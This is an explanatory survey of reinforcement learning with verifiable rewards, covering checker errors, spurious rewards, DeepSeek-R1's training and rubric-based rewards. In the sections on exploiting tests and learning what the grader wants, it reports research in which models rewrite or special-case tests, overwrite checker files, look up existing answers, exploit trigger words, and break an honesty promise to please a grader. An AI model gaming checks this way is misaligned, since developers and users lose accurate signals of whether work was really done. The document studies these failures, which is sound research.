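Many of the rejected answers differ from the key only in appearance. *TinyV* (2025) describes a checker that rejects "f(x)=2x" because the key has spaces around the equals sign. Another answer failed because it used ∞ where the key had +∞. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers also have trouble when an answer uses different units from the key.

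Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a period, so any rejection had to be a mistake and nobody needed to judge the answers. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites.

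Most of these mistakes should be easy to fix, because spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures with the library's default settings. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers. It allowed a difference of 0.01 percent to tolerate rounding, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Models don't write all of these forms equally often, so Xin's percentages don't show how many errors occur in training.

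When a checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, training makes the policy less likely to produce that solution, which slows learning. The policy can also learn to work around the checker. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made the checker reject correct answers written in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. One partial remedy is to have a small language model recheck each rejected answer. This improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer.

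### Wrong answers that checkers accept

Weak tests let incorrect code pass. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. A model trying to solve the tasks would probably produce such fixes less often, because the attacker was looking for them.

Even a low error rate matters when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose every right answer passes and 5 percent of wrong answers also pass. For every 100 replies, the rewards go to:

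| Problems the model solves | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 83% |

The tests are equally strict in every row, but passing them is much weaker evidence of a correct answer when the problem is hard. GRPO also gives a single success the most weight on hard problems.

The model can still learn in the last row if the errors are random. A right answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer earns an average of 0.05. More generally, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

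1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Training favors right answers on average as long as they are rewarded at a higher rate than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, which reduces the difference between the two rates to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5 percent to 72 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, the difference is zero, and the model learned nothing. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

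Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker accepted any reply that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. The word almost never helped solve the problem, but it always earned the reward, so training made it more common. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

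Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. A checker with a 5 percent error rate can be safe if its mistakes are scattered, but disastrous if they all share a feature the policy can reproduce. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on mathematics, so it is less clear how well this holds for large coding agents.

### Exploiting the tests

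A model that edits files and runs commands has more ways to get a wrong answer past a checker. It may be able to change the tests or write code that recognizes a test and returns the expected result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this by making the tests contradict the written task. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. The instructions told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

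OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9 percent in a comparable set of short programming problems. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when the researchers told it to pass all the tests, and 1 percent when they told it to stop and report any faulty tests.

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because the models could pass only by cheating and had up to ten attempts with access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used different tasks and found exploit rates ranging from 0 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

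Newer models have the same problem. Gui tested coding models from 2026 on 20 difficult tasks, in an environment designed to keep them from finding the solution. Nearly all the models searched for an existing answer at some point instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that they learned this from training environments where the answer was available. That is plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

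A study that Gupta and Joshi review gives some direct evidence that training can produce such behavior. Eight models trained with a checker whose files they could overwrite, and two learned to overwrite them. Imitating another model first made the cheating worse for some models. Researchers trained six models on the other model's examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six then started to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

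### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

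The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. The documents for one copy said the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Putting this information in the prompt might not have worked, because models sometimes recognize such statements as a test.

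In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. These figures show how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, across 14 coding evaluations. As training continued, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve a grader, the model's choices changed much less during training.

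This is strong evidence that the model's behavior responded to information about the grader, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. It is weaker evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. The size of the trend varied between tasks, and there was only one run, so other training methods might have a different effect.

### Why guessing pays

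A right-or-wrong reward also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Under Tülu 3's rule, a correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 1 point on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know." If 4 of 16 replies are lucky guesses and the rest earn 0, GRPO gives each lucky guess +1.73 and every other reply −0.58, whether it is an honest "I don't know" or a confident mistake.

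A developer could subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *c* and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

*c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with *c* = 3 when it is more than 75 percent likely. But a penalty can train a model not to attempt problems it could learn to solve. If it solves a problem one time in ten, its average reward for trying is −0.8 when *c* = 1, so it may learn to stop trying before it improves. The best penalty depends on whether the developer wants the model to explore hard problems or to give users reliable answers.

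### Rewards that ignore the answer

We might expect RLVR to need a checker that is right at least some of the time. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500 and improved by these amounts:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
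|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each reply had a 50 percent chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

In one family of models, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This did not hold for other families, and Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with random rewards.

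Shao and colleagues think training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got about 61 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code more than 90 percent of the time.

Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction, because the pushes cancel out on average. The researchers found that clipping upsets this balance. With the usual limit of 20 percent on changes to a token's probability, a token at 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72 but can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts decreases in the probability of common tokens more than increases, which favors what the model already tends to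 write. When the researchers turned clipping off, the reliable improvement disappeared.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic it could not have memorized. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random ones made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes that spurious rewards activate memorized answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

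Memorization may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is and carry no useful information about the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that some models outside the Qwen family also improved with random rewards, and they consider the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

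A higher score after RLVR does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the checker. A convincing study would also train with random rewards, include more than one family of models, and use problems written after the model's pretraining. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Yet of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

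This casts less doubt on Tülu 3, which started from Llama models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is harder to assess because none of these studies tested its base model. DeepSeek released that base model months after the 2024 AIME, so the model may have memorized some of the problems. But R1-Zero gained 62 points on that contest, while random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 10.

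## Why checkable tasks suit reinforcement learning better

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with checkable rewards alone. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek also used preference scores, but only briefly, because it had found that the policy learned to raise them without giving better answers. R1 therefore allows a comparison of the two kinds of reward within one project.

### DeepSeek-R1's two kinds of reward

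*DeepSeek-R1* describes four training stages after pretraining. The developers fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, trained it on reasoning tasks with checkable rewards, and fine-tuned it again on about 800,000 examples. They finished with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and only the last 400 included preference rewards.

The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies compared by DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure the winning and losing replies were similar in length. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on 106,000 replies labeled safe or unsafe. It received the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, while the helpfulness model received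 only the answer.

Despite these precautions, the helpfulness reward kept rising in one run while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems (Supplement B.5). DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the plot alone can't establish that. InstructGPT also lost ability on some tests while people liked its replies more, and DeepSeek doesn't report whether readers liked the later replies less. Still, a developer watching only the reward would have missed a serious loss of ability.

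The model's scores after each stage show what the two rewards contributed:

| | First fine-tuning | Checkable rewards | Second fine-tuning | Both kinds of reward (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

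Checkable rewards raised the math score by 15 points and barely changed the chat scores. The last stage raised both chat scores sharply. Reasoning tasks alone had not done so earlier, so the 400 steps with preference rewards probably caused most of the gain.

Some of that rise may reflect the preferences of AI judges. A language model grades both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. But R1 also did well with human voters on Chatbot Arena, where a week after its release it shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in the rankings corrected for style.

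### "Just barely RL"

DeepSeek's experience fits an argument that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) made in *RLHF is just barely RL*, five months before R1 came out. Karpathy's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won. Karpathy imagines DeepMind training it the way developers train chatbots. People would have picked the board position they preferred from each pair, a reward model would have learned from perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and AlphaGo would have learned to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

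Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. People's impression of a position, which he calls a "vibe check", can be wrong about who is winning. Worse, the program would soon find odd positions that the reward model had never seen and happened to score very highly. Chatbots have the same problem. After too much training, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores that text very highly. Developers can add such examples to the training data, but the policy will find others. Karpathy says developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and DeepSeek stopped after 400.

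The comparison with Go is strongest for tasks that have an equivalent of winning. If someone asks for a working program, running the code is a much better test than a reader's impression of it. The comparison is less convincing for a joke or the letter to the estranged brother, where the reader's reaction is most of what matters. The reward model can still predict that reaction wrongly, but there is no hidden final score separate from it.

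Karpathy also conceded that preference training is useful, and it did help produce InstructGPT, ChatGPT and their competitors. But he doubted that it could take models past human ability, as training had done for AlphaGo.

In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. OpenAI released o1 the next month. Both o1 and R1 demonstrated this kind of RL for math and code, but several of Karpathy's examples of open-ended tasks, such as summarizing an article or telling a joke, still have no objective reward.

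### Wei's "verifier's law"

A year later the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned a similar observation into a prediction. Wei claims that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Training works best, according to Wei, when a task has five properties:

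- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as separating right from wrong.

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

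Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei points out, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. We therefore have few measurements of progress on hard-to-check tasks to compare with. The prediction is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and nobody can be sure that a task AI has failed at was solvable. Still, AI's recent progress on open problems in mathematics is what we would expect from Wei's law.

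Karpathy and Wei both treat checkability as one advantage, but it consists of several, and preference scores do not lose on all of them.

### What a score means and how it goes wrong

For the problem 17 × 24, a score of 1 means that the reply ended in 408, whereas a high helpfulness score means that a judge would probably have preferred the reply to the alternatives. In R1's training the judge was DeepSeek-V3, so the score was a second network's estimate of how helpful to a user DeepSeek-V3 would judge the reply to be. An error by either network could train the policy to give less helpful replies.

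A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's replies become less like the examples the model was trained on. A checker that compares final numbers applies the same rule to every solution, however unfamiliar. The policy may find loopholes in a checker, but a developer who discovers one can usually correct the rule. Correcting a reward model means retraining it, and DeepSeek gave the extra resources and complexity this involves as a second reason for not using one on reasoning tasks.

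If a checker makes no mistakes, more optimization can only help on the problems it checks. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive this from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability μ, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy is right with probability

μ · e^(1/β) / (μ · e^(1/β) + 1 − μ)

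If a reference model is right 20 percent of the time, the trained policy is right 40 percent of the time with β = 1 and 97 percent with β = 0.2. By contrast, in the earlier example of a user's false claim, light training on the preference score reduced sycophancy, but stronger training increased it.

Real checkers make mistakes, and programmed rewards often measure more than correctness. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about RLVR on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which a programmed reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

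### The cost of judging millions of replies

R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million replies. At one minute per reply, a person would need 44 years of full-time work to judge them all. A trained reward model can score a reply in one pass through a network. Scoring a single reply this way therefore doesn't take much more compute than using a checker, and may take less than running a large set of tests.

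Checkable tasks suit reinforcement learning better because their scores are easier to keep accurate. A reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes, whereas an answer key stays correct. Most of the work for a checker happens before training, when someone prepares the key or writes the tests. Wei describes this preparation as a way to make tasks easier to check. Reading someone else's code for errors is slow, but anyone can check a program in seconds if good tests already exist.

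Some tasks have a clear right answer but remain slow to check even after that preparation. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a small gain next to its improvement in math.

### Recognizing answers that nobody could write

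In preference training, labelers judge answers instead of writing them, which Karpathy considers an especially important advantage over imitation. Few labelers could write a good poem about paperclips, but many could pick the best of several. The policy can therefore learn to write better poems than its labelers would, as long as they can recognize good ones.

The labelers' judgment still limits training. When people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with hard reading and programming questions, training rewards both.

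A checker may not have this limit. A proof checker can accept a proof that no mathematician has thought of, and tests can accept a faster program than any engineer has written. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them. When it searches for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, it can measure each attempt without needing the best possible answer. An answer key is less powerful because somebody must already know the answer. R1-Zero's math problems had known answers, but the policy could learn a method from them that might also work on problems without known answers.

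### When every reply fails

Checkers have a serious weakness on hard problems, because a wrong answer usually gets no reward, however close it was. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 62 in every 63 groups of 16 replies contain no success and so give no training signal. Guessing a long random password is an extreme case. A guess takes an instant to check, but training can't help because every wrong guess gets the same reward of zero.

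A reward model scores every reply, so if a policy writes 16 poor versions of the letter to the brother, the least clumsy one can still score highest, and the policy can improve from there. This lets preference training start from almost any level of ability. Scoring every reply helps less with a math problem, where 16 wrong answers would differ mainly in how convincing they look.

Verma treats a reward stuck at zero as a common failure and advises first checking that the software reads the answers correctly. After that, developers can award partial credit, such as a share of the reward for each test passed. But partial credit brings back some of the problems of a preference score. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may need only a small correction, or it may use a method that can never pass the tenth.

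Developers can also start with easier problems or fine-tune the model on worked solutions until it sometimes succeeds. Both methods depend on a stronger starting model, which is one reason training on checkable tasks worked well only after pretraining had improved.

### Training a model to reason with preference scores

The models best known for long written reasoning learned it from checkable rewards, but the method doesn't require a checker. A developer can let the model reason before it answers, score the answer with a reward model, and strengthen the reasoning that led to high scores. DeepSeek did this in the last 400 training steps of R1. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested the approach more thoroughly in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*.

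The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models on about 7,500 requests that people had sent to chatbots. They trained each model in two versions, one that reasoned before replying and one that didn't. Among models that had been fine-tuned beforehand, the reasoning versions scored between 3.3 and 8.2 points higher on average across three chat tests. AI judges graded those tests, so the researchers also ranked replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the reasoning model's reply for 31 of the 50 prompts (62 percent). If each reply were equally likely to be preferred, a result at least this favorable to the reasoning model would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

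This counters the claim that reasoning can improve only through tasks with right answers. But preference scores still have weaknesses, and the results depended heavily on the reward model. With a strong reward model, a reasoning Llama model averaged 39.0 on the chat tests, compared to 14.8 with a weak one.

Reasoning also helped the policy find flaws sooner. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely", then counted how many replies used it:

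| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models eventually exploited the bonus almost every time. With the ordinary reward, the model without reasoning added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own answer or ended with a question inviting the user to continue. The reasoning model's habits are harder to remove with a simple correction for format.

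Training on preference scores also worked poorly for skills that a program could have checked. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed 75.6 percent of instructions such as "do not use commas" before this training and 57.1 percent afterwards. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model, which had trouble detecting whether a reply had followed the instruction. Llama's score on MATH-500 was 45.2 percent both before and after, so learning to reason about chat requests did not improve its mathematics.

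### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves more problems after RLVR may have learned something new, or it may just be more likely to find solutions it could already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

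With one try per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, one of the math tests, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries at each.

For example, suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten test problems on each try. It scores 5 percent on average with one try and almost 100 percent with 128. If training raises its chance to 90 percent on seven problems and reduces it to zero on the other three, it scores 63 percent on average with one try but never more than 70 percent, however many tries it gets.

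Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, it had reached the right answer by valid reasoning at least once. They concluded that RLVR made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but sometimes caused them to lose others. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

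DeepSeek partly agrees, saying that R1's base model was pretrained on so much mathematics and code that it could already generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems as well as the total number solved. It reports that some problems the model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. The total can therefore fall even while the model gains abilities. Training on problems the model already solved often could make the losses larger.

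Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on grade-school math. Its score rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one try per problem and from 94.5 to 96.9 percent with 256 tries. They conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start, partly because simple detectors trained on its internal activity got no better at spotting mistakes in reasoning. But the gain with 256 tries is the opposite of the loss that Yue and colleagues found, and a model that starts at 94.5 percent has little room to show new abilities.

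Several groups have asked whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on the game could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. Some structures remained difficult even when they took no more steps than easier ones.

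Other results are less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do every step separately. The models in *OMEGA* (2025) learned individual math skills well but mostly failed on problems that required two skills at once, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

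*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of this by arguing that making single steps more reliable can make new multi-step solutions possible. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 tries, so even 256 tries would produce a correct solution only about 1 percent of the time. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem 36 percent of the time, even though the only change is that each step is more reliable.

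The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with enough tries the base model could write almost anything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence from inside models hasn't settled this either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that became active only during training, but a new feature doesn't necessarily mean a new ability.

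The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models new abilities, and suggests that the answer depends on the task. Training mostly makes the model more reliable on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new abilities on tasks the base model can only just manage. The experiments fit that description reasonably well. They give much less support to the idea that RLVR can teach a strategy with no basis in what the model already does. However, most of them used small models and short training runs, so they are a poor guide to what the largest systems can learn.

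### What checkable training leaves out

A checker rewards only what its rule covers. Besides mixing languages in its reasoning, R1-Zero was weak at general writing. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 87.6 for R1, and followed 46.6 percent of checkable instructions, compared with R1's 83.3 percent. But it beat R1 on a Chinese math olympiad, 88.1 percent to 78.8, and on graduate-level science questions, 75.8 percent to 71.5. The training that made R1 more pleasant to use seems to have weakened it somewhat on problems with right answers.

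Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether models trained on math were good at chat. The best of four such models averaged 37.4 on tests of chat and creative writing, while the researchers' own preference-trained models averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because some of the math models had learned largely by imitating R1's solutions.

One of the four, a Qwen model, was trained with reinforcement learning on math directly after pretraining. It averaged 25.5, slightly below the standard chat version's 29.8 but far above the pretrained model's −5 (one of the tests allows negative scores). Training on math alone appears to have made it much better at chat, probably because it learned to answer the question and stop.

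Training on checkable tasks can also make a model worse at playing a character. Oh and colleagues trained the same model in several ways and tested how consistently each version kept to an assigned role. The score fell from 3.19 before training to 3.06 after RLVR on math problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of problems reduced it more, to 2.53.

A reward for right answers can change a model's style even though it doesn't measure style. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a plain style and half in the style of a small child, and that 60 percent of the plain answers are right but only 30 percent of the childlike ones are. If training keeps only the right answers, two-thirds of them will be in the plain style. Oh and colleagues reduced this effect by adding varied characters to the training prompts. The reward still depended only on the answer, but the role-playing score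 rose to 3.41 and math accuracy did not fall.

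## Making subjective quality easier to check

A program can check whether a sum is correct, but it can check only a little of what makes a letter good. Developers have tried to make this kind of quality easier to check by breaking open-ended requests into smaller questions with clearer answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a condolence letter of under 150 words to Daniel, a colleague whose mother, Margaret, has died. A program can count the words and check for both names. A language model acting as judge can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter mentions the death or offers help. Readers who agree about everything else may still disagree about whether the letter is moving, which is a matter of taste.

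The program's checks are far from enough, since a reply consisting only of "Daniel, Margaret" would pass them all. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in publicly released models, which followed more instructions after RLVR on checkable instructions but wrote worse replies. Their remedy adds a bonus for replies to which the frozen reference model assigns high probability, given the request alone. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters then followed more instructions while reply quality stayed near or above its original level. The bonus needs no judge, but it favors replies the reference model might have produced anyway, so it is better at preserving quality than at improving it.

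### A rubric for every prompt

Rubrics extend checking to questions that a program can't answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. The models saw a reference answer to each question and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, each with a label for its importance. During training, a judge model decides which criteria a reply meets, and

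reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

For the condolence letter, a rubric with the researchers' weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Margaret's death | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Expresses sympathy to Daniel | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Includes a specific memory of Margaret | Important | 0.7 | No |
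| Offers practical help | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids telling Daniel how to grieve | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

This letter earns 3.2/3.9, or 0.82. If the only criterion is "the answer is 408", the formula gives the ordinary reward for an arithmetic problem, so RLVR is a special case. In another version, which worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply one rating from 1 to 10, so no one has to choose weights.

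Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline was a model trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. Relative to the baseline's scores, training with rubrics gave improvements of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed checklist for all prompts, with items such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt because it missed what each question required.

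A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from:

| What the judge used | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer produced almost two-thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without one was about as useful as the reference answer, and combining the two worked best. This is encouraging for medicine, where a good answer contains particular facts. But a rubric can copy an error from the reference. One rubric requires a particular dose of sodium bicarbonate because the reference answer recommends it. If that dose were wrong, training would reward the mistake.

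GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model accepts. The GPQA result doesn't have this weakness, because its questions have right answers.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

A model that writes a rubric has to infer what people care about, but labelers sometimes explain their judgments in comments. *RLBFF*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, turns these comments into principles that a reply either satisfies or doesn't. If a labeler writes that a condolence letter is "nicely short but never mentions his mother", the letter gets a yes for brevity and a no for mentioning the loss. The reward model learns to predict these answers, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only which letter labelers prefer. A developer can also choose which principle to apply when using the reward model.

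These reward models did better than Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data. The best one scored 86.2 percent on RM-Bench, the test of resistance to misleading style, and 81.4 percent on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers in subjects such as math and code. Neither test measures how well the model predicts taste. The researchers also used their reward model to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or beat o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three chat benchmarks and cost less than 5 percent as much to run. Language models grade all three benchmarks, so this result depends on AI judges too.

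### Matching key words in a reference answer

Open-ended replies can also be rewarded with almost no judging during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini write reference answers, pick out the key points and short keywords in them, and write small programs to check features of style such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary software computes one score for content and one for style, then averages them to get the reward.

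For each key point, the content reward is

length of the longest run of keywords in the right order / number of keywords in the reply or the reference, whichever is larger

The run can skip over other keywords. Suppose the reference letter uses "Margaret", "garden", "roses" and "call", in that order. A reply that uses "Margaret", "roses", "garden" and "call" has three of them in the right order, so it scores 3/4. A reply that repeats each of the four words three times has a run of four, so it scores 4/12. Counting which keywords appear would give both replies full marks.

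The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on 10,000 prompts. These are the averages over five tests for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 |
| Reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | 28.3 |
| Ordered keywords and style checks | 31.1 |
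| The same, but only counting which keywords appear | 17.8 |

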